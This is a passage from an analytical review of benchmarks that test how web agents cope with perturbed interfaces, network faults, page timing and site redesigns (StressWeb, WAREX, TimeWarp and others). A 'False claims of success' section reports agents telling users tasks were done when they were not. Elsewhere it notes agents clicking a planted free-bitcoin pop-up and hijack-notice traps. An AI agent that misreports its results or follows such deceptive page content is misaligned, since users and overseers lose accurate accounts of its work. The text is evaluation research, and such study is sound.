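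The prompt may also have encouraged the wrong kind of correction. Its instructions for a failed action are to try another selector or adjust the coordinates, which makes sense when the agent has missed its target. Here the agent had found the right target but used the wrong type of action.

The step limit makes the results even harder to interpret. With no notice, the agents averaged 91 steps per run, so a large share of runs must have ended at or near the 100-step limit. Bai and colleagues write that GPT-5.2 needed over 60 additional steps in this setting, but that can't be correct. GPT-5.2 averaged 66.4 steps on the clean sites, so the limit allows an average increase of at most 33.6 steps, and the results table shows an increase of 29.3.

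Despite these doubts, the loops are good evidence that these agents, in this set-up, rarely changed their approach when an action didn't work. Live websites also require such changes, but in more ordinary situations. A menu may open only when the pointer rests on it, a date field may reject typed text, or a "Continue" button may stay inactive until the user ticks a box. A benchmark of such cases would test the same ability with problems that an agent is much more likely to meet.

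### False claims of success

A failed task does more harm if the agent reports success. A user who is told that the agent couldn't order a laptop can try another way, but one who is told that the order was placed may discover the failure only when no laptop arrives.

Bai and colleagues divided the number of tasks that agents claimed to have completed by the number they had actually completed. Agents overestimated their success even on the clean sites, and perturbations increased the overestimate. With the double-click changes, the ratio rose as high as 5.3, meaning that fewer than one claim in five was true. Most of the models overestimated their success, though by different amounts.

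The ratio can rise because an agent fails more often, even if it is no worse at recognising failure. Suppose an agent reports success on every task it completes and on one in five of the tasks it fails. If it completes 50 tasks out of 100, it claims 60 successes, a ratio of 1.2. If a perturbation reduces the completed tasks to 10, it claims 28 successes at the same rate of misreporting, and the ratio rises to 2.8. To reach 5.3 with 10 completed tasks, it would have to misreport 43 of its 90 failures. The reported increase probably reflects both more failures and a greater tendency to misreport them.

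The share of failures that an agent reports as successes would be more useful than the ratio, because it doesn't rise automatically when a tester makes failures more common. It could still vary with the type of failure, since an element that appears selected after a single click looks more like progress than an unchanged page.

### The case for exaggerated perturbations

Bai and colleagues built StressWeb for diagnosis, which requires control over causes that testers don't have on live websites. Testers can also adjust the strength of each perturbation, such as the failure probability or the amount of visual distortion, so a critic who finds a failure probability of 0.35 too high can use 0.02 instead.

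The first part of this defence is convincing. Since nothing else of importance changed, we know that pop-ups lowered these agents' scores. The second part describes a possibility that the study doesn't use, since it reports results at only one level of severity. Tests at several levels would show whether the losses grow steadily or appear only once failures become frequent. Without them, we can't work out the score at 0.02 from the score at 0.35. The two imaginary agents above, for example, differ enormously at the higher rate but hardly at all at the lower one.

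Bai and colleagues acknowledge that ten websites cover little of the web's variety, and that their test mostly applies perturbations one at a time, although disturbances on live websites can coincide. These limits could make the test too easy. An agent may cope with a pop-up or a failed click, but give up when the click that should close the pop-up fails. The high failure rate could instead make the test too hard, so it is unclear whether the test overestimates or underestimates reliability on live websites overall.

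### Similar tests on other sites

Several other groups have tested agents with altered interfaces. *GUI-Robust* (2025) covers seven kinds of anomaly, but it is a fixed dataset with one reference sequence of actions per task. It can't show whether an agent would recover from a mistake, because the interface doesn't respond to what the agent does. In *D-GARA*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) interrupted agents on Android phones with permission requests, battery warnings and update prompts, and found that the agents performed substantially worse.

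In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) studied milder changes. They wrote six simple browser applications, including a calendar, a messenger and a shop, and varied their appearance and content. The eight versions included a dark theme, an ornate font, a German translation and misleading descriptions. Seven agents attempted 15 short tasks, such as adding an item to a to-do list, with more than 10,000 runs in total.

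The best-known result is that the success rate of Kimi-VL, a small open model, ranged from 4% to 63% depending on the version, counting only tasks it solved in at least one version. Over all tasks, its range was 2% to 29%. The stronger models were much steadier, with Claude 4 Sonnet between 69% and 82% and GPT-4o between 78% and 84%. GPT-4o scored lowest in the default version, so none of the changes lowered its overall score. If the runs were spread evenly, each of these scores has a standard error of about three points, and chance alone could explain GPT-4o's range.

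An effect can also depend on how the developer sets up the agent. UI-TARS, a model that sees only screenshots, fell from 41% in the default version to 5% with the dark theme. Dark themes are common on live sites, so this weakness could be serious, but a smaller screen removed most of it. In a separate test with the dark theme, UI-TARS scored 6% at 1920 × 1080 pixels and 61% at 1280 × 720.

In one small experiment, Ullrich and colleagues chose fonts, colours and languages for their popularity on the web. StressWeb's designers did not choose their perturbations this way. When GPT-4o had access to the accessibility tree, it completed all three to-do list tasks in every version. UI-TARS did the same except with the font Roboto, where it scored 33%. With screenshots alone, GPT-4o failed every task in every version. Three easy tasks are too few to prove that common design choices are harmless,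 and an agent that always scores 0% or 100% can't reveal a small effect. Still, these results show no sign of the general decline seen in StressWeb.

The applications are also simpler than live ones. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), which compares agent benchmarks, rates OpenApps as only partly realistic because it doesn't have all the functions of commercial products.

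Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used newer models and more realistic pages in *RealGUINoise*. They saved copies of pages from sites such as Amazon, BBC News and YouTube, then altered the code to add obstacles such as consent banners, pop-ups with tiny close buttons, fake search bars and loading that never finishes. The copies look like the originals and can still run scripts, but they aren't connected to the original servers. Of the five web agents tested, four used GPT-5.5 and one used Claude Opus 4.8.

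All five lost between 13.8% and 42.9% of their clean scores on the altered pages. Newer models therefore still have the problem, although this benchmark and StressWeb are too different to compare directly. The software around the model mattered a great deal. With GPT-5.5, the Self-Operating Computer agent fell from 85.6% to 71.4%, while the WebVoyager agent fell from 31.3% to 17.9%. StressWeb ran all its models through the same software, so its scores may reflect that software as much as the models.

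These percentages are generous because Wu and colleagues gave each agent three attempts at a task and counted a success if at least one worked. A user who asks an agent to book a flight wants it to work the first time. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a score of 71.4% would mean that a single attempt succeeds only 34% of the time (1 − 0.66³ ≈ 0.71). If the agent always completed some tasks and never completed the others, a single attempt would succeed 71.4% of the time. The true single-attempt rate is between these two figures.

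The limit of ten steps per attempt is strict, however, although people completed a sample of the altered tasks within it.

Some alterations led agents to act unsafely. The share of runs in which the Claude agent did nothing unsafe fell from 98.6% to 78.6%. Some alterations are deliberate traps, such as one that sends the agent to a page with a notice that it has been hijacked, so the test partly measures resistance to deception.

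The study also tested slow-loading pages, which none of StressWeb's six perturbations produces. Changes to the timing of information, such as long loading times and sudden redirects, reduced success by 35.3%, the largest loss of any category, compared with 16.0% for changes to a page's appearance. The 35.3% figure includes tests on phones, where incoming calls interrupted the agent.

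## Delays and faults injected into the connection

A page that is easy to use at every moment can still cause an agent to fail, because the agent acts some seconds after it looks. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case on the Forbes homepage. The agent sees the page in its normal form and picks a place to click, but while it is deciding, an advertisement loads and covers part of that place. The click lands on the advertisement, and the browser goes to the advertiser's page.

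Testers can cause such faults without changing a site's code, by delaying or replacing the traffic between the site and the browser. Kara and colleagues built WAREX to do this and have used it on both simulated and live websites. Their results include one of the few cases where the same perturbation had different effects on the two.

### Acting on an old observation

During asynchronous loading, a page's scripts add or replace elements whenever their data arrives, and nothing synchronizes these changes with the agent's steps. Browsers have no standard way to freeze a page while an outside program selects its next action.

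Jiang and colleagues define the resulting error precisely. Let *s*_c be the state of the page when the agent observes it, and *s*_u the state when its action takes effect. Bind(*a*, *s*) is the element or value that action *a* refers to in state *s*. The action goes wrong when

*s*_c ≠ *s*_u and Bind(*a*, *s*_c) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*_u).

On the Forbes page, the agent chose to click the article, but the page changed before the click landed, and it hit an advertisement instead. Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on pages that changed in this way and found the weakness in agents of all designs, whether they read screenshots or the page's structure.

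This definition leaves out the opposite mistake, acting too early. A click on a button that doesn't respond yet does nothing, even though it refers to the right element throughout. The two mistakes affect fast and slow agents differently. Suppose two agents each take a screenshot one second after a page appears. The fast one decides in one second and clicks at 2 seconds, while the slow one takes eight seconds to decide and clicks at 9. Each takes its next screenshot one second after clicking. The table shows how they fare on three pages.

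| What the page does | Quick agent | Slow agent |
|---|---|---|
| The button starts to respond at 3 seconds | Its click has no effect | Its click works |
| An advertisement covers the button at 5 seconds | Its click works | It clicks the advertisement |
| A message is visible from 4 to 7 seconds | It sees the message in its screenshot at 5 seconds | It never sees the message |

The slow agent passes the first test without detecting the delay or having any special skill at handling slow pages. A faster version of the same model might do worse. On the second page, the agent's slowness is the only problem. If a price changes once a minute at a random moment, the chance that it changes while the agent is deciding is 1/60 (about 2%) for the quick agent, which takes one second, and 8/60 (about 13%) for the slow agent, which takes eight.

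A longer delay doesn't always make the test harder. Suppose a banner normally appears after half a second, before either a fast or a slow agent takes its screenshot. If a tester delays the banner by three seconds, it appears while the slow agent is deciding where to click, and that click can go wrong. If the delay is ten seconds, the banner appears after both agents have clicked, and neither click goes wrong. A score measured with one length of delay is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would score with another.

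Agents also miss messages like the one in the third row in practice. *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (2026) shows a login page that briefly displays an instruction to click "Refresh" after a cache error. Agents that relied mainly on the current screenshot missed the instruction and repeatedly clicked "Login". An agent that kept track of what had appeared between its steps completed the task.

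The obvious remedy is to take a new screenshot and decide again, but this takes time too. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) tests this remedy with a moving balloon. At two pixels per second, Qwen3.8-27B hit the balloon in every trial when it kept to its original action. When it decided again from a newer screenshot, it missed every time, because the balloon had moved further by the time the second decision was ready. When the balloon jumped 96 pixels and stayed there, deciding again worked in 99% of trials. Most layout shifts on web pages are probably more like the jump, since the page stops moving once a late image has loaded. A carousel or a live auction is more like the drifting balloon.

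Jiang and colleagues propose a more lightweight check. Their program records changes to the page while the model selects an action, and inspects the record just before the action. If a change could affect the action, the program cancels the action and notifies the user. This cuts the time in which a change can go unnoticed from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. On a simulated site where pages never change on their own, the check would never cancel an action, so a tester couldn't measure its benefit or how often it stops a harmless click.

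### Timing failures in ordinary web tests

Software developers had this problem long before there were web agents. They write scripts that open a site in a browser and click through it to check that it still works, often using the same drivers that agents use. Some of these tests are flaky, meaning they sometimes pass and sometimes fail with no change to the code. They are useful evidence about agents because the developer has already specified which element each step acts on, so intermittent failures can't come from misreading the page or planning badly.

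Timing is the main cause of flaky tests. *An Empirical Analysis of UI-based Flaky Tests* (2021) attributes 45% of the flaky tests it examined to asynchronous waits. Some of these tests used data before it arrived, some used an element before the browser drew it, and others depended on the timing of an animation. Lam, Muşlu and colleagues (2020) found that asynchronous waits were also the most common cause in Microsoft's projects.

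Pei, Sohn and colleagues studied these failures more closely in *Non-Flaky and Nearly-Optimal Time-based Treatment of Asynchronous Wait Web Tests*. They ran candidate tests 100 times each and kept the 49, from 26 projects, whose results varied. In 36 of these, the script failed while looking for a particular element. Most of the other 13 had a fixed wait that was too short. Developers repaired 31 of the 49 by adding or lengthening a wait, including 18 where they could have waited for the element itself. Pei and colleagues suspect that it is often hard to tell which element to wait for. An agent on an unfamiliar site has the same difficulty, since it doesn't know what is still missing.

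The waits were short, averaging 466 milliseconds in the flaky tests and 1,282 milliseconds after the repair. WAREX's ten-second delay is nearly eight times the repaired average. But developers often run such tests close to the server, so ordinary users may need longer waits.

In *An Empirical Study of Web Flaky Tests*, Pei, Sohn and Papadakis (2025) examined a second sample, made up of 123 flaky tests from 49 projects, and traced 32.5% of them to interactions between the DOM and an event such as a click. About half of the repairs (50.4%) synchronized the test with the page's elements.

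Flakiness can also affect how a page looks. Pei, Sohn and Papadakis (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Web Visual Flakiness*, collected 262 cases in which a page's structure or appearance varied unpredictably, 144 from web projects and 118 from Chromium, the open-source browser project. In 34.7% of the web cases and 10.2% of the Chromium cases, something happened too early or too late relative to the element it needed. In one case, the page tried to put the cursor in a text box before the box was ready, so what a user typed might not appear. Developers fixed this by adding a five-millisecond delay. Fonts and stylesheets that loaded late accounted for another 9.5% of all cases.

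A tester can use these studies to decide which timing faults are worth simulating, but not to estimate how often those faults occur on live websites, because the percentages are shares of known failures rather than of page loads. The researchers also found their cases by searching for words such as "flaky", and the study of 49 tests searched for words like "wait" and "timeout". Many of the faults were in the test scripts rather than the sites. Developers had repaired most of these cases, so users of the current versions may never encounter them.

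### How WAREX alters traffic

WAREX is a proxy, a program that relays messages between the browser and the website. Most web traffic is encrypted, so an ordinary proxy could not read it. Kara and colleagues therefore install the proxy's own certificate on the test machine, which makes the browser accept the proxy as the website. The proxy then keeps two encrypted connections, one to the browser and one to the real server, and can read and change everything that passes between them.

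When the browser requests a page or file, the proxy compares the request with the tester's rules. Each rule specifies a type of fault and a frequency. It can apply to one exact address or to every address that matches a pattern, and it can take effect on, for example, the third request for a page, every third request, or a set number of requests at random. If no rule applies, the proxy passes on the server's answer unchanged. Otherwise it delays or replaces the answer. The agent sees the result and chooses its next action, so Kara and colleagues can observe whether it recovers instead of inferring this from the record of a run without faults.

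The method doesn't require access to the agent's or the website's code. The proxy alone seems to affect performance only slightly. When Kara and colleagues ran each benchmark through it without injecting any faults, accuracy did not drop, although tasks took about 10% longer.

They tested three faults:

- For a network error, the proxy adds a ten-second delay and shows an error page instead of the site.
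- For a server error, it returns code 500, which means that something has gone wrong on the server.
- For a script fault, it holds back JavaScript files for ten seconds, so that some buttons or images look broken or missing.

The proxy can add elements too. In one test on simulated sites, Kara and colleagues inserted a pop-up that offered free bitcoin and led to another website. GPT-4o clicked the offer in 109 of 112 tasks. But they found that agents typically dealt correctly with harmless pop-ups that had a close button, which suggests that ordinary pop-ups don't have to be as damaging as StressWeb's were.

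### Scores with and without faults

Kara and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on three benchmarks, using a different agent program for each. They ran 660 tasks on WebArena's simulated sites, leaving out the map. They also ran all 112 tasks of REAL, which replicates sites such as Amazon and Uber, and all 643 WebVoyager tasks on live sites. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, as reported in the 2025 version of their paper.

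| Condition | WebArena (simulated) | REAL (simulated) | WebVoyager (live) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 12.4 | 17.0 | 42 |
| Network error | 3.7 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Network error, with instruction to refresh | 7.1 | 3.6 | 41 |
| Server error | 5.3 | 7.1 | 30 |
| Server error, with instruction to refresh | 9.0 | 8.9 | 41 |

After network errors, the agent kept 30% of its clean score on WebArena, 26% on REAL and only 5% on WebVoyager, which uses live sites. After server errors, it kept 43%, 42% and 71%, respectively. The share kept on live sites was therefore the lowest of the three under network errors but the highest under server errors.

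The step counts show that the agents failed in different ways. On WebArena, the average run shrank from 12.6 steps to 3.2 after a network error, because the agent declared the task impossible and stopped. On WebVoyager, the average run grew from 17.1 steps to 24.4. Kara and colleagues suggest that this agent, too, reported tasks as infeasible once it saw that the connection was broken. But an agent that gave up promptly would take fewer steps, so most of these runs must have continued for a long time without progress.

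Server errors did less harm on WebVoyager because the agent's developers had programmed it to go to Google when it met an error or a CAPTCHA, and from there it could find another way to the information. The 71% retention therefore reflects this agent's programming and doesn't show that server errors are easier to recover from on live websites.

### Telling the agent to refresh

Kara and colleagues then added to the prompt that browsing may involve temporary errors and that the agent should refresh the page rather than use Google. This brought the WebVoyager score back to 41% after both kinds of error, almost the same as without faults. The text of their paper gives the gain after server errors as only 0.25%, but their own results show a rise from 30% to 41%.

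GPT-4o's score of 2% on live sites looked like a severe weakness, but adding a few sentences to the prompt removed it. The model was evidently already able to refresh a page and mostly didn't try. This is good news for developers, but it means the original score is a poor guide to how the same model would perform in a product with a better prompt.

The instruction helped much less on the simulated sites. The agent's score on WebArena after network errors rose only from 3.7% to 7.1%, and runs were still half as long as normal, so the agent probably still gave up early. On REAL the score fell from 4.5% to 3.6%, a difference of one task out of 112. Runs there grew from 6.3 steps to 19.0, slightly longer than on the clean sites, so the agent didn't give up early, but it still completed almost no tasks.

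It is hard to say why, because Kara and colleagues don't report how often the network and server errors occurred. If the proxy breaks a page once, a single refresh restores it, but if it breaks every second request, the agent will soon hit another error. How the model interprets the error also matters. With the same instruction on REAL, another model, Qwen2.5-VL, reloaded pages 90 times after server errors but only twice after network errors.

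There was also no clean run with the new instruction. If the instruction also helped agents with ordinary loading problems, it would raise the clean score too, and the true retention would be lower than these numbers.

The instruction states that the error is temporary, which an agent on a live site has to find out for itself. Refreshing doesn't fix lasting faults and can do damage. Suppose the laptop shop returns an error page just after the agent clicks "Place order". The order may have gone through, and an agent that refreshes and submits the form again could buy two laptops. The safe response is to check the list of orders first. A test that rewards prompt refreshing would penalise this caution or, at best, give no credit for it.

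Training can have a similar effect to the instruction. In the 2026 version of their paper, Kara and colleagues report that training a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on examples of agents recovering from WAREX's faults improved its recovery rate by 88.9% in relative terms. That could mean a rise from 9% to 17% or from 45% to 85%. If the training examples always reward a refresh, the model may also learn to refresh when it shouldn't.

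### Choosing realistic faults

*ReliabilityBench* (2026), which tests agents that call software tools, handles this problem more explicitly. It defines a fault by three properties: the probability of injecting it, its effect on the response, and whether a retry can succeed. A retry can succeed after a brief timeout, for example, but not after an account is suspended. A web test with both kinds of fault could distinguish agents that recognise when retrying won't work from those that always refresh. In WAREX, refreshing is the expected response to all three faults.

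WAREX also leaves the frequency to the tester, who can therefore choose almost any severity. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) instead bases its mixture of faults on failures observed in real software projects. It studies agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. Its proxy can delay a call, drop it silently, return an error or alter the content of the answer. Each fault has a setting for how long it persists, and a fixed random seed makes the schedule repeatable for an agent that makes the same calls.

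A tester should be able to do something similar for websites by recording the errors and delays that real visits encounter, including how long they last and which ones coincide, and replaying them through a proxy. The reported failures of software projects are a biased sample, since people report what annoys them, but they are a better starting point than round numbers such as WAREX's ten-second delay or StressWeb's failure probability of 0.35.

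### Slow scripts on simulated and live sites

Of the three faults, the script fault is the most interesting for predicting live performance. On WebVoyager, where the proxy delayed five requests per task, Kara and colleagues report a change in success of +2%. With 643 tasks, each score has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the result is consistent with no effect or a small loss. Success was more sensitive to the fault on the simulated sites of WebArena and REAL. Taken at face value, these results suggest that a test on simulated sites would have predicted a problem that was nearly absent on the live ones.

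Kara and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of scripts. The simulated sites load few, so each delay is more likely to affect something important. Five delays would affect every script on a simulated page that had five, but only a tenth of those on a live page that had fifty. Many scripts on live sites also serve advertising or record visits, and delaying those wouldn't affect an agent. In REAL, the interceptions even affected files that control page layout.

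This is plausible, and it points to a general problem with reusing a perturbation on a different site. Delaying five requests disrupts a small site much more than a large one, even though the tester's settings are identical. To compare the two sites fairly, a tester would have to delay the same share of scripts on each or, better, the scripts that the task depends on.

The agents also used different browser drivers. Those on WebArena and REAL used Playwright, and the one on WebVoyager used Selenium. Kara and colleagues found that delays of more than five seconds noticeably hurt the Playwright agents, while the Selenium agent got worse only beyond 30 seconds. The main test used a ten-second delay, which was long enough to hurt the Playwright agents but not the Selenium agent. The drivers alone could therefore have produced the whole difference in results, even if the websites had been identical.

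The thresholds don't prove this either, because they have the same confound. Every Playwright agent ran on simulated sites and the only Selenium agent ran on live ones, so the 30-second tolerance might come from the driver, the agent's own waiting time or the live pages. The agents' observations also differed, since the one on WebArena had only the accessibility tree, while the other two also had a screenshot, in which a half-loaded page is easier to recognise.

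Under network errors, the live benchmark had by far the worst retention, and an instruction to refresh reversed the result. Both findings are a reason not to conclude that live sites are simply more forgiving. The study used one agent per benchmark, so every comparison it makes between simulated and live sites is also a comparison between agents.

Existing tools could separate the effect of the agent from the effect of the site. WAREX works with any agent that uses a network, so a tester could run the WebVoyager agent on REAL's replicas and the REAL agent on live sites, with the same model, step limit and delays. If slow scripts hurt both agents on the replicas and neither on the live sites, Kara and colleagues would be right about the scripts. If the WebVoyager agent, which uses Selenium, coped on both kinds of site and the REAL agent, which uses Playwright, struggled on both, the original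 contrast would have had little to do with simulation.

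## Redesigns and older versions of the same site

Refreshing a page can clear a brief network error but not a redesign. If the laptop shop moves its sort menu behind an icon, the menu may stay there for years, and every agent that uses the shop has to find it. Redesigns are also harder to simulate than faults, because the tester needs a second working version of the site with the same products and tasks.

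### Three depths of redesign

The shallowest redesigns change a page's code but not its appearance. If a developer gives the "Add to basket" button a new class name, the page looks the same to a person or to an agent that works from screenshots, but a stored selector that uses the old name no longer matches the button.

At the second depth, the page looks different but the same steps still complete the task. The shop might adopt new colours, move its search box and replace the word "Basket" with an icon. An agent that works from screenshots has to recognise the new design, though the accessibility tree may hardly change.

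The deepest redesigns change the workflow, as the laptop shop's new warranty page does. In the decision process described earlier, a new workflow changes both what the agent observes (*O*) and what its actions do (*T*). Redesigns at the first two depths change only *O*, as long as the agent picks its target afresh on each page.

Real redesigns often combine changes at all three depths. A tester who changes everything at once can measure the total drop in reliability but can't tell which depth caused it.

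### What breaks recorded scripts

Software testers have good evidence of how websites change between versions, because the changes break their scripts. A record/replay tool saves a person's clicks and typing on one version of a site and repeats them on later versions. For each step, it stores a locator, such as a selector, that identifies the element. *Leveraging Flexible Tree Matching to Repair Broken Locators in Web Automation Scripts* (2021) distinguishes failed tests, which have exposed a fault in the site, from broken tests, which no longer apply, for example because the button they click is gone.

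In *Why Do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?*, Hammoudi (2016) studied 453 versions of eight open-source web applications. Hammoudi recorded tests on the earliest version of each application, ran them on the next version, repaired whatever broke, and repeated this for each later version, finding 1,065 breakages in total. Hammoudi based a classification of the causes on the first five applications, and it fitted all 343 breakages from the other three without changes. It has five groups: locators that no longer find their element, values that changed or disappeared, page reloads that became necessary or unnecessary, user sessions that became longer or shorter, and pop-up boxes that developers added or removed.

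Locators caused 73.6% of these breakages, according to *ReproBreak* (2026), a dataset of broken locators. Both shallow and deep changes can break a locator, so this doesn't mean that three quarters of the changes were shallow. A locator would break if a developer renamed an attribute, which users can't see, changed a link's text, which they can see, or moved a button to another page, which requires a new workflow.

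An agent that chooses its target from the current page would keep working after many of these changes, because it doesn't need the old attribute name to find a button still labelled "Submit". But some of the remaining breakages, such as those from new pop-up boxes, could stop both an agent and a script. The figures therefore measure how often a stored route stops working, which is probably much more often than an agent would fail.

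Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, studied large live websites instead of open-source applications such as Joomla, which Hammoudi used. They started from Mind2Web, a 2023 dataset of tasks that people had carried out on popular sites, and converted the recorded steps into scripts for 120 of those sites. In late 2024 they ran a selection of the scripts on the live sites and repaired the ones that failed. Within six months, 81.7% of the repaired scripts had broken again.

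Mind2Web tasks average 7.3 actions. If the repaired scripts were this long and each step broke independently, about 21% of steps must have broken in six months (0.79^7.3 ≈ 0.18). If scripts broke at a constant rate, about 6% would break in a week.

Zhang and colleagues also blame some of these breakages on the design of the scripts and the limits of the automation tools. In one example, a script selects the ages of two children on the travel site Agoda. The menu for the first child is still disappearing when the script looks for the second child's age, so it picks an option from the wrong menu. That failure can occur on an unchanged site, so the rate of breakage from redesigns alone must be lower than 81.7%.

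### How TimeWarp recreates old designs

These studies show what changes between real versions, but they didn't test agents. TimeWarp, which Ishmam and Marino released in March 2026 and have since revised, tests agents on three simulated sites: an encyclopedia modelled on Wikipedia, a news site modelled on BBC News, and a shop modelled mainly on Amazon.

Each site has six versions. Versions 1 to 5 imitate designs from successive periods between about 2000 and 2025, although version 5 of the shop imitates Temu instead of Amazon. Version 6 is a minimal design used as a control. All versions of a site use the same data, such as the shop's 1.18 million products. The 231 goals are also the same in every version, which makes 1,386 tasks. Differences in an agent's score between versions must therefore come from the interface or from chance.

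Ishmam and Marino wrote the versions with the help of coding agents, basing them on archived pages. Where the archive had gaps, they had to guess. For instance, they couldn't find Wikipedia's article pages from 2001, so they extended the main page's design to them.

The versions differ at all three depths. Older versions arrange pages with HTML tables, while newer ones use modern layout code. The oldest version of the encyclopedia has its search box at the bottom of the page and finds only exact titles, whereas later versions suggest articles as the user types. On the newest version of the news site, an agent must click an icon before it can type a search. The first three versions of the shop put product details on separate pages, and versions 4 and 5 put them in tabs on the same page. Version 5 also has pop-up advertisements.

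For 229 of the 231 goals, a program scores the agent's final answer. When the agent buys something, the shop displays a confirmation code that depends on the product and the chosen option, and the agent must report that code. Renaming a page element therefore can't cause a scoring error, as it can in parts of WebArena.

People completed 97.1% of the tasks on every version, and Ishmam and Marino conclude that the designs don't affect how hard the goals are. However, the scores are identical partly because of how they were measured. Participants first attempted each task on one randomly chosen version, then retried the tasks they had failed, and some of the harder ones they had completed, on all six. For many easier tasks, a single success therefore counts for every version. The human baseline also doesn't show whether people needed more time with some designs.

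### Scores across versions

Ishmam and Marino tested six small open models, the largest with 12 billion parameters. They chose open models because they also wanted to train them, which requires access to the models' weights. They used 128 goals for training and the remaining 103 for testing, and averaged the results over three runs.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that two of the models completed before any training. A marked screenshot has numbered boxes around the elements, as in WebVoyager. The spread is the difference between the best and worst versions.

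| Model and input | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 (control) | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, HTML | 27.8 | 23.3 | 22.6 | 24.6 | 20.4 | 27.2 | 7.4 |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, accessibility tree | 20.7 | 22.0 | 24.6 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 23.9 | 8.1 |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, marked screenshot | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.4 | 14.2 | 21.0 | 18.8 |
| Gemma-3 12B, HTML | 13.3 | 12.6 | 14.6 | 18.4 | 12.9 | 19.7 | 7.2 |
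| Gemma-3 12B, accessibility tree | 19.7 | 15.2 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 15.8 | 21.7 | 6.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B, marked screenshot | 7.4 | 9.1 | 10.3 | 14.8 | 9.7 | 14.5 | 7.4 |

Ishmam and Marino conclude that agents with visual input are more vulnerable to redesigns. The results for Qwen-3 VL 8B support this, since its spread was more than twice as large with marked screenshots as with text. Gemma's spread was about the same with every input in the table, but it lost half of its best score with marked screenshots and about a third with text.

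Most of Qwen's spread comes from the three oldest designs, which agents seldom encounter today. The change from version 4 to version 5 is more like a redesign that a current site might undergo. With that change, Qwen lost 7.2 points with marked screenshots, 8.1 with the accessibility tree and 4.2 with HTML.

The smaller spreads could largely be due to chance. If every goal were equally hard for the agent and its runs were independent, each score would have a standard error of about 2.4 points. The best and worst of six identical versions would then differ by about six points on average. The true effect of chance is probably smaller, because agents fail some goals whatever the design. Even so, a spread of seven or eight points is only weak evidence that the designs matter, while a spread of 18.8 points is strong evidence.

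Chance causes a similar problem for a second measure, the flip rate. This is the share of goals that an agent completes on at least one version and fails on at least one other. Qwen-3 4B, a text-only model, had a flip rate of 75%. Ishmam and Marino treat a flip as a sign that the version caused the failure. But suppose an agent has a 20% chance of completing any goal, whatever the design. With one run per version, its expected flip rate is

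1 − 0.8⁶ − 0.2⁶ ≈ 74%.

Qwen-3 4B completed about 20% of its tasks, so its flip rate could be almost this high even if the designs had no effect.

### Training on one version or several

The designs had a clearer effect on agents that Ishmam and Marino trained on a single version. GPT-5 produced the training examples by carrying out the training tasks on each version. The agents in the next table read the accessibility tree.

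| Model and training versions | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 (control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B, untrained | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Qwen-3 4B, trained on v1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Qwen-3 4B, trained on v5 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| Qwen-3 4B, trained on v1–v5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |
| Qwen-3 4B Thinking, trained on v1 | 14.6 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.9 | 9.7 | 13.3 |
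| Llama-3.1 8B, trained on v1 | 18.1 | 15.9 | 12.0 | 17.8 | 7.1 | 11.7 |

After training on version 1, Qwen-3 4B scored lower on each successive design, falling from 23.0% to 9.7%. Ishmam and Marino conclude that failure increases with the amount of change. Results from the other two models, which had the same training, support this less well. Llama scored almost as well on version 4 as on version 1, and the Thinking model's score hardly changed between versions 2 and 4. All three models did worst on version 5, but its pop-ups and hidden search box probably make it harder regardless of how much it differs from version 1.

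Training Qwen on version 1 raised its score on that version by one point but lowered its score on version 5 by nine. A developer who trained and tested an agent on only one simulated design would see a small improvement and miss a much larger loss on another.

Training on versions 1 to 5 raised Qwen's score on each of them to between 30% and 32%. It also scored 29.7% on version 6, which it had not seen in training, compared with 12.9% after training on version 1 alone. Training on all six versions raised its overall score from 20.4% to 37.7% and Llama's from 0.7% to 27.0%, but the Thinking model's score fell from 28.8% to 27.4%.

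This result seems to favor training on several designs, but two features of the experiment weaken the evidence. Five versions provide about five times as many training examples as one, so the gain could come partly from the number of examples. Ishmam and Marino did find that adding examples from a single version soon stopped helping, while adding examples from all six kept helping. However, the agents trained on the single version learned only which actions to take, while those trained on all six also learned from GPT-5's reasoning and plans.

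The other weakness is the choice of version 6 as the unseen design. Its shop pages average only 4 interactive elements, compared with 35 in version 5. A site's next redesign is unlikely to be that simple. Training on versions 1 to 4 and testing on version 5 would be more informative.

Ishmam and Marino also give a mathematical argument for training on several versions. Let *k* be the number of training versions and *M* the number of examples from each. They treat the versions as independent random draws from all the designs that a site might have. With high probability, the average error on a new version then exceeds the error on the training examples by at most

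*B*√(*c*/*kM*) + *B*√(*c*/*k*),

where *B* is the largest possible error on one example, and *c* depends on the number of possible agents and the required confidence. More examples from the same version reduce only the first term. Going from one version to five more than halves the second term, because √5 is about 2.2.

In practice, *B* and *c* are so large that this limit can't predict any actual score. "Error" also measures how poorly the agent reproduces GPT-5's recorded responses, which isn't the same as failing a task. Each real redesign starts from the design before it, so redesigns aren't random draws.

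### How realistic the versions are

To check their versions, Ishmam and Marino measured features whose history on the web is well known, such as the number of style rules on a page and the code that adapts it to phones. In all three sites, these features generally increased from version 1 to version 5, as they did on the real web. This is unsurprising, since the versions imitate archived pages. It confirms that the imitation was broadly successful, but doesn't show that the differences between versions resemble the changes an agent will face.

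They also report that the number of interactive elements on the shop's pages varies eightfold between versions, and the length of the accessibility tree fourfold. These ranges include the control, which has the smallest values. Among the five historical designs, the variation is only about 1.7-fold for interactive elements and twofold for the tree.

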